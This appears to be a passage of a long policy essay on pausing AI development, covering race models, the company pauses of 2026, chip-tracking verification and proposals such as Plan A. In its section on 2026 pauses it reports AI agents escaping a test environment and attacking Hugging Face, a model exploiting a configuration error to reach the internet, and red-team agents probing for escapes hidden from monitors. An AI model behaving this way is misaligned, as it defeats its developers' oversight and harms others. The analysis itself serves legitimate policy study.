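The rule also assumes that the gap will certainly be permanent, but a rival would struggle to make it permanent within a year. Suppose the rival has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding, and the pauser otherwise catches up completely. With yearly doublings, the reflection has to add only about 1.7%. With three-month doublings, it has to add about 5%, instead of 375%. Whether a lone pause is wise therefore depends more on the chance of permanent exclusion than on the size of the temporary gap.

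The rival might also learn from the pauser's reflection. A pauser that has worked out something about ethics wants its rival to copy it, unlike a company with a new robot design. If the rival's use of resources improved by as much as the pauser's, the required gain would fall from 25% to about 8% with yearly doublings, and from 375% to 22% with three-month doublings. However, a government that refused to pause may not welcome the pauser's conclusions. If it took up only a tenth of the improvement, the required gains would be 21% and 144%.

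### How much worse the rival would be

A pauser will probably exaggerate the difference between v and w. The argument for reflection is that our own values may be badly wrong, and anyone who takes that seriously should hesitate before deciding that a rival's values are half as good. It may be more useful to ask whether the rival would reflect later, before using the resources. If it would, w could be high even if the rival's present values are poor, but w could be very low if the rival's leader would write his current opinions into a permanent constitution.

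*Beyond Existential Risk* gives reasons to doubt that almost any winner would eventually use its resources well. The argument for that view is that people soon have all the personal comforts they want but can go on spending on moral causes indefinitely, so someone who owned a galaxy and had even a weak wish to do good might devote nearly all of it to that. But some people might want to live as long as possible, or collect star systems as a hobby. If many people each wanted to be the richest, no amount of wealth would satisfy them all. Others might sincerely try to do good by filling space with temples to their favoured god. A dictator might even avoid finding out what is good, so as not to change his mind.

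If the pauser expects its rival to do harm, w is negative and the pause has to achieve more. With yearly doublings, if the rival would do as much harm with each unit as the pauser would do good, reflection must double the value of the pauser's share.

An actor that cares only about its own power would never pause to reflect. It gives no weight to what its rival does with the resources, and better values don't make it more powerful. Since s′ is always smaller than s, it would refuse to pause even at 3% growth, when an impartial actor would need its values to improve by less than 1% to justify pausing.

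### When a pause changes the risk of catastrophe

Even a selfish actor has a reason to pause if carrying on might kill it. *Beyond Existential Risk* divides the value of any action into two parts:

(P′ − P) × K + P′ × (K′ − K).

P is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K is the value of the future if humanity avoids one. P′ and K′ are their values if someone takes the action. For the two powers, K is s × v + (1 − s) × w.

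Suppose again that the rival would do half as much good with each unit and that output doubles every year. A year's pause that taught the pauser nothing would reduce K by a ninth. It would still be worthwhile if it raised the chance of survival by an eighth, for example from 80% to 90%. If output doubled every three months, the chance of survival would have to rise by 42%. If the risk of catastrophe started below 29%, even removing it entirely wouldn't be enough.

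An actor that cares only about its own power needs a larger reduction in risk, because it counts any power that passes to its rival as a loss. With yearly doublings, its chance of survival would have to rise by half, for instance from 60% to 90%. With three-month doublings, it would have to rise more than eightfold.

But a lone pause might make a catastrophe more likely. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, argues that if one developer stopped while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Small changes in risk greatly change how much reflection has to add. In the case with yearly doublings, it had to add 25%. If the pause lowers the chance of survival from 90% to 85%, it has to add 38%. If the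 pause raises that chance to 95%, 13% is enough.

Whether rivals would be less careful depends partly on why they take risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that take risks only to win. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI. The project succeeds with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

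Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the teams' "enmity". If e is 0.5, a team values a rival's success half as much as its own, which corresponds to w being half of v in the decision rule.

When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader wins, and its safety level is

safety = lead / e, up to a maximum of 1.

If the leader chooses a safety level of x, a follower that is a distance Δ behind can win only by choosing slightly less than x − Δ, which gives it an expected value of about x − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is x × (1 − e), where e is enmity. The highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to race is therefore Δ / e. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

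In the model, the teams are safer when they know less about capabilities, including their own. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own and 42% if both know both. A company that pauses and announces how powerful its newest system is might therefore make the race more dangerous. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that would reduce enmity. In this example, halving the enmity reduces the 42% to 23%.

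"Racing to the Precipice" suggests encouraging teams to merge, since fewer teams usually means less danger. Its formula also implies that a team might reduce the danger by leaving. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1, 0.9 and 0.4, with an enmity of 0.5. The leader is only 0.1 ahead, so there is an 80% chance of disaster. If the leader withdraws, the team at 0.9 is 0.5 ahead of its only remaining competitor and can be completely safe and still win. The former leader does better by quitting, because it values its rival's safe win at 0.5 and could expect only 0.2 by staying in.

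This conclusion is almost the opposite of Anthropic's, but it depends on strong assumptions. The leader has to leave for good, and everyone has to know it. A rival that expects the pauser back in a year still has a reason to hurry. All the teams also have to understand the danger equally well, whereas a real developer may take risks because it thinks they are small or because it wants revenue. If several teams are close together, one departure barely changes the gap between those that remain. Anthropic's argument is more convincing for a race among many developers who disagree about the risks, but a visible and lasting withdrawal might make the winner more careful in a contest between two powers that both fear the technology.

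### Spending a lead

A leader can also stop for less time than its rivals need to catch up, which people who work on AI policy call spending or burning a lead. In the race model, a leader with an enmity of 1 can give up to its full lead for safety and still win. With an enmity of 0.5, it can give up twice as much, because the follower would rather lose to a careful leader than win recklessly. A follower that thinks the danger is imaginary wouldn't hold back, so a prudent leader should count only on its lead.

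Leads are hard to measure. An American developer that relied on Epoch AI's average lag of seven months for Chinese models and paused for six would expect to stay a month ahead. But the lag was sometimes only four months, in which case the developer would end up two months behind. Rivals may also be closer than they look because developers use new models privately before releasing them. Followers can also keep copying during the pause.

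A leader that pauses can stay ahead and still lose some of its share of output. Suppose the leader's whole economy is seven months ahead of its rival's and output doubles every year. The leader produces 60% of their combined output. After a six-month pause, it is one month ahead and produces 51%. It has lost about nine percentage points, the same as an actor that pauses for six months from an equal start and falls from 50% to 41%. If the two sides eventually divide resources in proportion to output, pausing reduces the leader's share of those resources by as much as it would if the leader had started level with its rival.

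A lead is most useful if whoever first reaches some point takes nearly everything, as might happen with superintelligence. The leader could then pause for slightly less time than its lead and lose almost nothing, but it would lose almost everything if it paused for slightly longer than its lead. It should therefore leave a large margin for error.

Proposals for short pauses differ mainly in when the pause should start and what should determine its length. An open letter in 2023 asked AI developers to immediately stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Critics objected that developers might need that long to prepare their next training run anyway. Chips would also keep improving during the pause, so AI might then advance suddenly instead of gradually. The most careful companies would be the most likely to comply.

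Supporters of a "surgical" pause would wait until just before AI becomes dangerous, then stop for slightly less time than the leader's lead over its rivals. They would wait because safety researchers learn more from a system close to the dangerous kind than from a weaker one. Bostrom also advises a late pause, moving quickly until the system exists and then stopping for months or a few years, but he doesn't tie the length to anyone's lead. A late pause also suits moral reflection, because better AI can do more of the thinking. Under accelerating growth, an early pause and a late one of the same length eventually leave the pauser equally far behind, so it makes sense to pause when a year's work would achieve the most.

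A surgical pause requires the leader to recognise when danger is near, but a company under commercial pressure can always put off pausing by deciding that its next system will be the dangerous one. The leader also should not launch just because its lead has run out, since its system may still be likely to kill everyone. In that case, it should launch only if its version would be safer than the one its rival is about to launch. If neither is acceptable, a lone actor has no good option.

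### What companies stopped in 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing the risks of its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures alone, but it promises to stay in line with them when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In effect, the company had adopted the idea of using a lead to pause and dropped its promise to pause without one.

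Critics took this as a retreat. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi's blog post about the company's record, describes an exchange between one critic, Nathan Calvin, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin's complaints include the abandoned commitment to slow or stop alone, and the company's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered with a list of decisions Anthropic had made to its own disadvantage, including delaying its model Mythos. They disagree partly about how much influence a company needs to do good, which s and s′ measure in the decision rule.

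OpenAI was the first to pause, after its AI agents broke out of a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, for the models the company was preparing to release. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It cited the attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and tests continued.

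That summer, Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments (the simulated settings in which models practise) for several weeks, according to its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

In September one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, training resumed on 1 October, so the pause began around 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. They found unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in OpenAI's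 own services, which let them move between systems and reach the internet. The company fixed these and barred frontier training from the internet. It said the agents had found no easy way to escape while hiding their activity from its monitors.

On 28 September Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November instead.

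Anthropic then postponed pre-training, the first stage of building its next models, from November to January as a precaution. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November and said that no incident or specific concern had prompted it. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and may last longer. Anthropic is also moving dozens of staff from model development to security, monitoring and safeguards.

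This is the closest case so far to a deliberate pause by one actor, and it came soon after the company had told investors it wouldn't slow down alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October, before selling shares to the public, as saying that slowing the frontier has to involve the whole industry and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it automates its own research. A six-week pause is compatible with that position if the company is ahead by more than six weeks. thezvi judged Anthropic's Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available at the time, and GPT-6.2 then disappointed customers. But Amodei gave caution as his reason and didn't claim to be using up a lead.

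These companies briefly paused some of their training to repair their security, not to consider what the future should be for, and they kept selling their existing models. Their experience is evidence about what a short research pause costs and whether it reduces risk, but we can't infer from it how large D would be.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its security work, without giving a total. The only figure it published is that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. With a fixed number of chips, a company that monitors its models this way can do only about 83% as much of that work. Over a year, it loses about two months of computing, much more than it would lose in a two-week or 11-day pause. The loss affects only the monitored work, but it lasts as long as the monitoring does.

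The revenue figures don't show a clear loss from pausing. OpenAI's revenue rose by about 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, which included the August pause, according to Expansión's *OpenAI no logra generar los ingresos que esperaba y enciende las alarmas* (2026). Anthropic, which had also halted some training that summer, increased its revenue by 45% to $16.8 billion. thezvi thought this was poor growth by Anthropic's standards and blamed customers' dislike of its recent models, its rules on keeping data and the strength of Astra, a model OpenAI had partly held back.

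OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* (2026) puts its annualised revenue at the end of November at $50 billion, about the same as in September and almost 20% below its target. Both reports link the shortfall to the weak reception of GPT-6.2, and Expansión also cites growing competition from Anthropic. The September pause and the shelved release may have contributed by leaving OpenAI with less training time, but nobody has separated their effect from other possible causes of a disappointing model. That would require comparison with a similar company that hadn't paused, and neither of these companies qualifies.

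Anthropic's shares rose 8% to $99 when Amodei announced its six-week delay, according to the Financial Times, as cited by HuffPost Greece. One day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, but investors would probably have sold if they had expected the delay to make Anthropic lose its position.

AI companies' relative standing can already change as fast as countries' would in an explosive economy. Revenue that grows by 45% a quarter doubles in less than six months. If Anthropic's revenue stood still for six weeks while an equal competitor kept growing at that rate, the competitor would end up 19% larger. If that competitor would do half as much good, the pause would have to improve the value of what Anthropic does by about 5% to make up for the lost ground. The actual loss should be much smaller, because a delay in pre-training doesn't stop sales of existing models, though it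 will affect customers later, when the next model arrives six weeks late.

Longer pauses would strain a company's finances. Anthropic has committed to about $450 billion of cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that thezvi quotes, and it can't cancel most of those contracts. Spread evenly, that is between $5 billion and $7 billion for every six weeks. Only part of this would be wasted, since Anthropic can use the chips to serve customers while it isn't training. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, a delay that also slowed sales could leave the company short of cash, because its revenue depends on how much customers use its models while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. With $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, it could easily survive a pause of weeks. A pause of a year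 would be much harder, since its customers would have a year to move to newer models elsewhere.

A company that pauses alone also benefits its competitors. In its prospectus, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warns that a serious accident with any developer's AI could cause a public backlash and sweeping regulation that hurt them all. If one developer pauses for six weeks to prevent such an accident, every developer benefits, but only the one that paused loses the time. Companies that care only about their own revenue will therefore pause less than would be good for the industry, even if they all agree about the danger.

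## How rivals could pause together

If all the main rivals paused AI development at the same time, none would fall behind the others, however fast their economies could have grown. But each would have a reason to continue in secret, and the faster its economy could grow, the more it would gain by cheating.

### What a hidden violation is worth

Suppose one power secretly keeps growing for a time t while the other keeps its word and stands still. If the violator's output doubles every D, its gain is

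gain = 2^(t/D) − 1.

An economy grows by 10% in about a seventh of its doubling time. If one side breaks a joint pause, the other has to detect it within that time to keep the violator's gain below 10%.

| How fast the violator grows | Gain after three hidden months | Time until the gain reaches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 0.7% | 3.2 years |
| 30% a year | 7% | 4.4 months |
| Doubles every year | 19% | 50 days |
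| Doubles every three months | 100% | 13 days |
| Doubles every month | 700% | 4 days |

At today's growth rates, a three-month violation of a joint pause would hardly matter, even if inspectors took three years to find it. If output doubled every month, a power that broke the pause for three months would end up eight times as large as an initially equal rival that kept to it, leaving the rival with a ninth of their combined output.

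In that time, a government has to find the violation, rule out a mistake, decide what to do and restart its own factories. With monthly doublings, a government that waits a week to be sure lets the violator get 17% ahead. It might prefer to restart on suspicion alone, and a false alarm could then end an agreement that nobody had broken.

The table overstates the danger in one respect, because no country could hide the growth of its whole economy. Suppose the violator hides a twentieth of its industry and the hidden part doubles every month. Its total output is 35% larger after three months and about four times as large after six. If the hidden part doubles only once a year, total output is less than 1% larger after three months. Hiding a small part of the economy is therefore worth the risk only when growth is extremely fast.

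### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson thinks the coordination needed for a long reflection would itself be a disaster. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), he argues that people's small everyday choices tend to move in the same direction, and within a few decades add up to changes so broad that reversing them would be enormously expensive. No government chose the fall in birth rates since the late nineteenth century, for example, and none has found a cheap way to undo it.

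A reflection that prevented irreversible change would also have to prevent this kind of drift, for centuries or longer. Hanson thinks that would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war, asteroid strikes or pandemics, and that it would deserve the name "world government". He also expects people living under it to grow used to a static world of debate about values, and many to come to see that world as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto the end, and the regime might continue forever.

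Some readers agreed that a long reflection sounded dystopian but thought the alternatives were worse, including AI destroying humanity or competition wearing away everything people value. Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* describes an economy of emulated human brains, replied that he would prefer an unconstrained version of that future to an eternal reflection. He also doubted that the constraints people chose after reflecting would improve that future. The dispute is partly about values, since he thinks a world of emulated brains contains more of what he cares about than today's world does.

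Another reply was that a reflection could allow many changes that are hard to reverse and forbid only those that are impossible to reverse even in principle. Hanson answered that the difference is in how many resources a reversal would take. If people are willing to commit enough of them and coordinate enough, it isn't clear that anything short of extinction is irreversible. This is a fair criticism of the word "irreversible", but an agreement doesn't need a perfect definition and could instead list a few forbidden acts, such as launching probes to other galaxies.

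*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that restricting physical progress could weaken people's reasoning and ability to make moral progress, so a reflection might become less effective the longer it lasted. Other readers pointed out that humanity barely changed its technology for tens of thousands of years, which suggests that people can live in a static world but gives less reason to expect that they would get much thinking done there.

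Hanson's argument is strongest against a pause of ten thousand years. He accepts that the world might slow change in a few areas for a limited time, and a one-year pause in AI research or space settlement would fit. But very fast growth makes even a short pause harder to enforce. If inspectors had to find any hidden robot factory on Earth within four days, a one-year halt to all industrial growth would need something close to the surveillance he feared.

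### Watching the chips

AI research is easier to monitor than most activities because it depends on large numbers of specialised chips. The United Nations' advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that developers can't train the most advanced AI without enormous computing power, which comes from large data centres. It adds that governments can count and withhold chips more easily than data and algorithms, which anyone can copy.

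Inspectors would have to check that each declared data centre does only what its owner claims, and that nobody has undeclared chips elsewhere. Searching for secret data centres may not work, since developers can increasingly train one system across many smaller sites. Tracking chips from the few factories that make them is more promising. A chip could also report its approximate location using a secret key stored inside it, although anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

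*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) uses chip tracking in a draft treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit how many calculations anyone could use to train an AI system and restrict dangerous research. People could keep using today's AI, so both economies would keep growing with it, and the treaty would stop only part of what makes growth explosive.

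The most detailed scheme is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, recommended in its July 2026 scenario *AI 2040*. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips and use sales records to find existing ones. They would then move the chips to licensed data centres that both sides could inspect. The project estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips.

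If a cheat could double the missing 1.5% of chips six times, it would have about as many as the inspectors knew about. But auditors would also watch the chip factories, so a secret project couldn't buy more chips and would have to rely on better software. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. A secret project is also less dangerous if the monitored projects keep advancing, because they have about 66 times as many chips, whereas under a complete halt only the secret project would advance.

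The cost of monitoring a pause looks small. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published for 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo's team puts the initial monitoring hardware at less than $10 billion, and expects it to add between 0.1% and 1% to the price of a new data centre. But governments couldn't have a verified pause next month, because the technology isn't ready. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that it will take one or two years to develop, and Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that the project itself concedes many of the essential systems don't yet exist.

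Friedman mainly objects to the claim that such a deal would be "trustless", meaning that it would work even if each side expected the other to cheat. Both governments would still have to trust the first declarations of how many chips exist, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes, and trust each other not to use inspections for spying. Monitoring can reveal that a country has broken a rule, but it can't give the country a reason to keep accepting the rule once its leaders, technology or relative strength have changed.

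A cheat might also hide more than chips. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds workable ways to verify many AI rules but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI, especially weapons. Few armies would let a rival inspect their drones. Robot factories are probably harder to check than data centres but easier than drones. Satellites can detect a large plant, but inspectors would have to go inside to learn whether it was making tractors or more robots.

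### Growing at the same speed

Rivals could agree to limit growth instead of stopping it. If both economies double once a year, neither gains on the other, and their citizens still get much richer. *Introducing Plan A* shows why the limit has to be shared. If the United States grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, the American economy would grow about nine times as much as the Chinese one over ten years.

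In Plan A, governments hold growth to one doubling a year by capping computing power, since chips are easier to count than the output of a robot economy. They let countries trade their allowances and confine AI-driven industry to special economic zones that all the parties monitor.

Citizens accept a growth limit more easily than a halt, so governments are less likely to abandon it. But a limit only slightly reduces the gain from a large violation. If a country cheated by doubling its output every month for three months while its partner grew at a rate of one doubling a year, it would end up 6.7 times as large as its partner, compared with eight times under a full stop. Small violations are also harder to notice under a limit than under a halt. A country that grew by 110% a year while its partner kept to 100% would be about 63% larger after ten years, and the violation might be hard to distinguish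 from an honest error in the statistics.

Growth under the agreement also makes its failure more dangerous. Kokotajlo warns in the 80,000 Hours interview that if the parties resumed racing after several years, they might have ten or a hundred times as much computing power as when they stopped, and AI would then advance much faster than it would have without the deal. He wants both sides to be able to destroy the data centres built since the agreement began. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a fuller summary of the interview, gives two methods. Each country could hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, or each could build its new data centres where its rival could destroy them without starting a world war, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

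Either method would return the two sides to roughly the computing power they started with. But by then much of each country's income would depend on those data centres, so a government could use its switch as a weapon to wreck its partner's economy, and a hacker who stole the codes could do the same. Nobody could erase what people had learned, either. Plan A requires companies to publish how they train their AI, which helps followers catch up and reduces their reason to cheat. In the Alignment Forum's discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader objected that publishing this research could not be undone if it turned out to be a mistake.

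Another reader proposed reducing the number of chips and banning research into better ones, so that anyone who left the deal would need as long as possible to restart. If a violator's output could double only once a year, inspectors would have 50 days to find the violator instead of four. But the proposal would also prevent much of the growth that is supposed to make the agreement popular.

### Promising each side a share

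Much of the temptation to cheat comes from the fear that whoever is ahead when space opens up will take most of it. Rivals could reduce that fear by agreeing in advance how to divide it. Suppose two powers guarantee each other 40% of the solar system's resources and compete for the remaining 20% in proportion to their output. A power that cheated its way to twice its rival's output would get 53% of the total, compared with 67% without the guarantee. With eight times its rival's output, it would get 58%, compared with 89%.

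Governments have divided unknown territory quickly before. *Carving up the future* gives the example of Spain and Portugal, which negotiated a treaty dividing the non-Christian world between them within 15 months of Columbus's return from his first voyage in March 1493. They had no maps of the Americas, and nobody was sure that Columbus had found a new continent. The treaty is why Brazilians speak Portuguese. But England, France and the Netherlands later took colonies in the Americas anyway, and the people who already lived there had no say.

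A similar treaty for space would have to survive a change in relative strength. A country that had grown to eight times its partner's size could ignore a promise it made when they were equal, unless AI systems that neither side controlled enforced it. Such systems would make the promise much more credible, but might also make it impossible to correct.

The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as a fair share. In the AI 2040 epilogue, as one reader describes it, everyone receives a tradable ticket worth on average a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, or about two galaxies if there are 20 billion within reach, as Ord estimates. Equal shares per person would give China about 17% of the total and the United States about 4%. Shares in proportion to output at market exchange rates would still give China about 17%, but the United States would get about 26%. Under equal shares,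 Americans would give up most of what their economy might otherwise claim, and the Senate seems unlikely to ratify that.

*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects that wealth held before advanced AI would become permanent property rights as some people bought other people's galaxies. Those who sold would be rich by 2026 standards but form a permanent underclass. Other critics worry about what owners would do with their property. The plan would forbid slavery and torture, but someone could instruct an AI to keep their descendants faithful to one religion forever. The plan's defenders replied that peaceful coexistence has worked better than religious wars, and that few settlers would keep the same dogma for more than a few thousand years.

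Bostrom describes a less drastic kind of guarantee, in which private investors and government investment funds around the world buy shares in the company that develops general AI. A Chinese fund that owned part of an American company would gain something if that company won the race. But that gain would depend on the American government letting the company pay its foreign owners, so the shares would lose value as relations between the two countries worsened.

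Any guarantee of this kind also conflicts with the purpose of a reflection, which is partly to decide who should own the galaxies. A treaty could fix minimum shares and leave everything else open, including how owners may use their shares, but the reflection could no longer decide those minimums.

### Postponing only the permanent choices

An agreement that postponed only settlement beyond the solar system would give rivals the least reason to cheat. Factories, hospitals and AI research could continue, so citizens would lose almost nothing. A country that cheated would gain very little, because a probe launched ten years after its secret one could reach a galaxy 2.5 million light years away at the same time by travelling very slightly faster. Inspectors would have years to find a violation, even if the economy on Earth were doubling every month.

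One reply to Hanson supports this choice. Its writer doubted that any society could ban treatments that let people live past 120 while philosophers debated whether ageless societies were a good idea, because too many people would want the treatments for themselves. It seemed much more feasible to delay an expensive technology that brings its owner no obvious benefit. A probe that takes two and a half million years to reach its destination is an unusually good example of such a technology.

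Such a narrow agreement would leave the race on Earth unchanged. If one side's economy kept doubling faster than the other's, that side could become large enough to decide alone what to do when the reflection ended, or whether to end it early. The agreement would not reduce the risk from AI itself either. Many of the changes Hanson worries about would also continue, so competition might already have determined people's values by the end of the reflection.

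The parties could extend the ban to large claims on the solar system, which would prevent a temporary lead from becoming a permanent one. Cheating would then bring a much larger gain, since solar collectors can be used to build more collectors. Launches from Earth are easy to detect, but once a country had industry among the asteroids, inspectors would need their own spacecraft to see what it was building. Forethought suggests helping democracies other than the United States play a larger part in making chips, or developing general AI through a multilateral project. Either would make it harder for one country to dominate and would give the others some means of holding the two largest to their promises.

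### The proposals of 2026

Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the release of AI 2040 on 9 July. In the scenario, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. From the early 2030s, both countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capability. In the mid-2030s, they stop at the level of the best human experts and use systems at that level to work on making AI safe. The plan also includes a short reflection, a debate about which values later systems should have.

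*Introducing Plan A* argues that the arrangement has to achieve its aims within a decade or two. Arms-control treaties weaken over time. The START agreements between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades before Russia suspended the last one in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran worked for barely two years. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually let someone train a dangerous system on a few hidden machines. To sustain a period of reflection lasting thousands of years, the plan would instead give trustworthy AI the power to prevent war and coups once humans have finished checking it.

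The July interview gave Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about the order of events. He told Lawfare in August that he regretted having nothing important happen in the scenario until the deal with China, because strong domestic rules would probably be easier to pass and would make a deal more likely. He was also encouraged by *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that about a thousand employees of AI companies signed after the scenario appeared. It asked for governments to be able to slow AI development and to coordinate this internationally. By his account, OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed it.

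Anthropic's Dario Amodei then published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. ANI's report on the essay, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), lists three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Evaluators could help verify a joint pause, but neither company promised to join one. Each company's pause that autumn was its own decision.

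On 25 September the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", President Trump's term for AI in general, along with a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese government's statement, which calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and let each side alert the other to serious incidents.

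After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements included the agreement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that disputes over AI chips continued and that the two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. So far neither country has accepted any limit on training, chips or growth. The incident channel could still help with a later agreement, since a government that can ask about a suspicious data centre is less likely to act on a false alarm.

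### Whether slowing hands over the lead

On the day he met Xi, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Xi had called in July for AI to be "a symphony of international cooperation". VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence before 2027. But Trump's stated position makes a treaty on the pace of AI unlikely while he is in office.

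Opponents of slowing down argue that any restriction on American companies benefits China. Kokotajlo answers that Chinese developers largely build on American progress, so slowing AI development in the United States would slow it in China too. That is plausible while Chinese models trail by several months and their developers can copy what the leaders publish or sell. This dependence would protect the American lead only until Chinese developers caught up, after which they would have to make their own discoveries or stop too.

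A joint pause doesn't have this weakness, but the leader may still lose something. If both sides stopped completely for a year and nobody copied anything, a seven-month lead would still be seven months when they resumed. Plan A deliberately lets followers catch up, and *Introducing Plan A* gives this as a reason for China to sign, since a country that is losing a race should welcome an enforced tie. The leader has the opposite incentive, because if output doubles every year, a seven-month lead gives it 60% of the two powers' combined output, and a tie would reduce that to 50%.

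A leader that cared only about its own power would accept the tie if the agreement raised the chance of avoiding catastrophe by more than a fifth. Kokotajlo thinks even Plan A would carry roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. On that estimate, the leader should sign if it puts the risk from racing above about 29%. If it expects to win 90% of everything by racing, it should sign only if it puts the risk above about 53%. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems are more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions, so he would sign in the first case and might in the second. Someone who puts the risk at 5% would refuse in both cases, even if inspectors could guarantee that China would never cheat.
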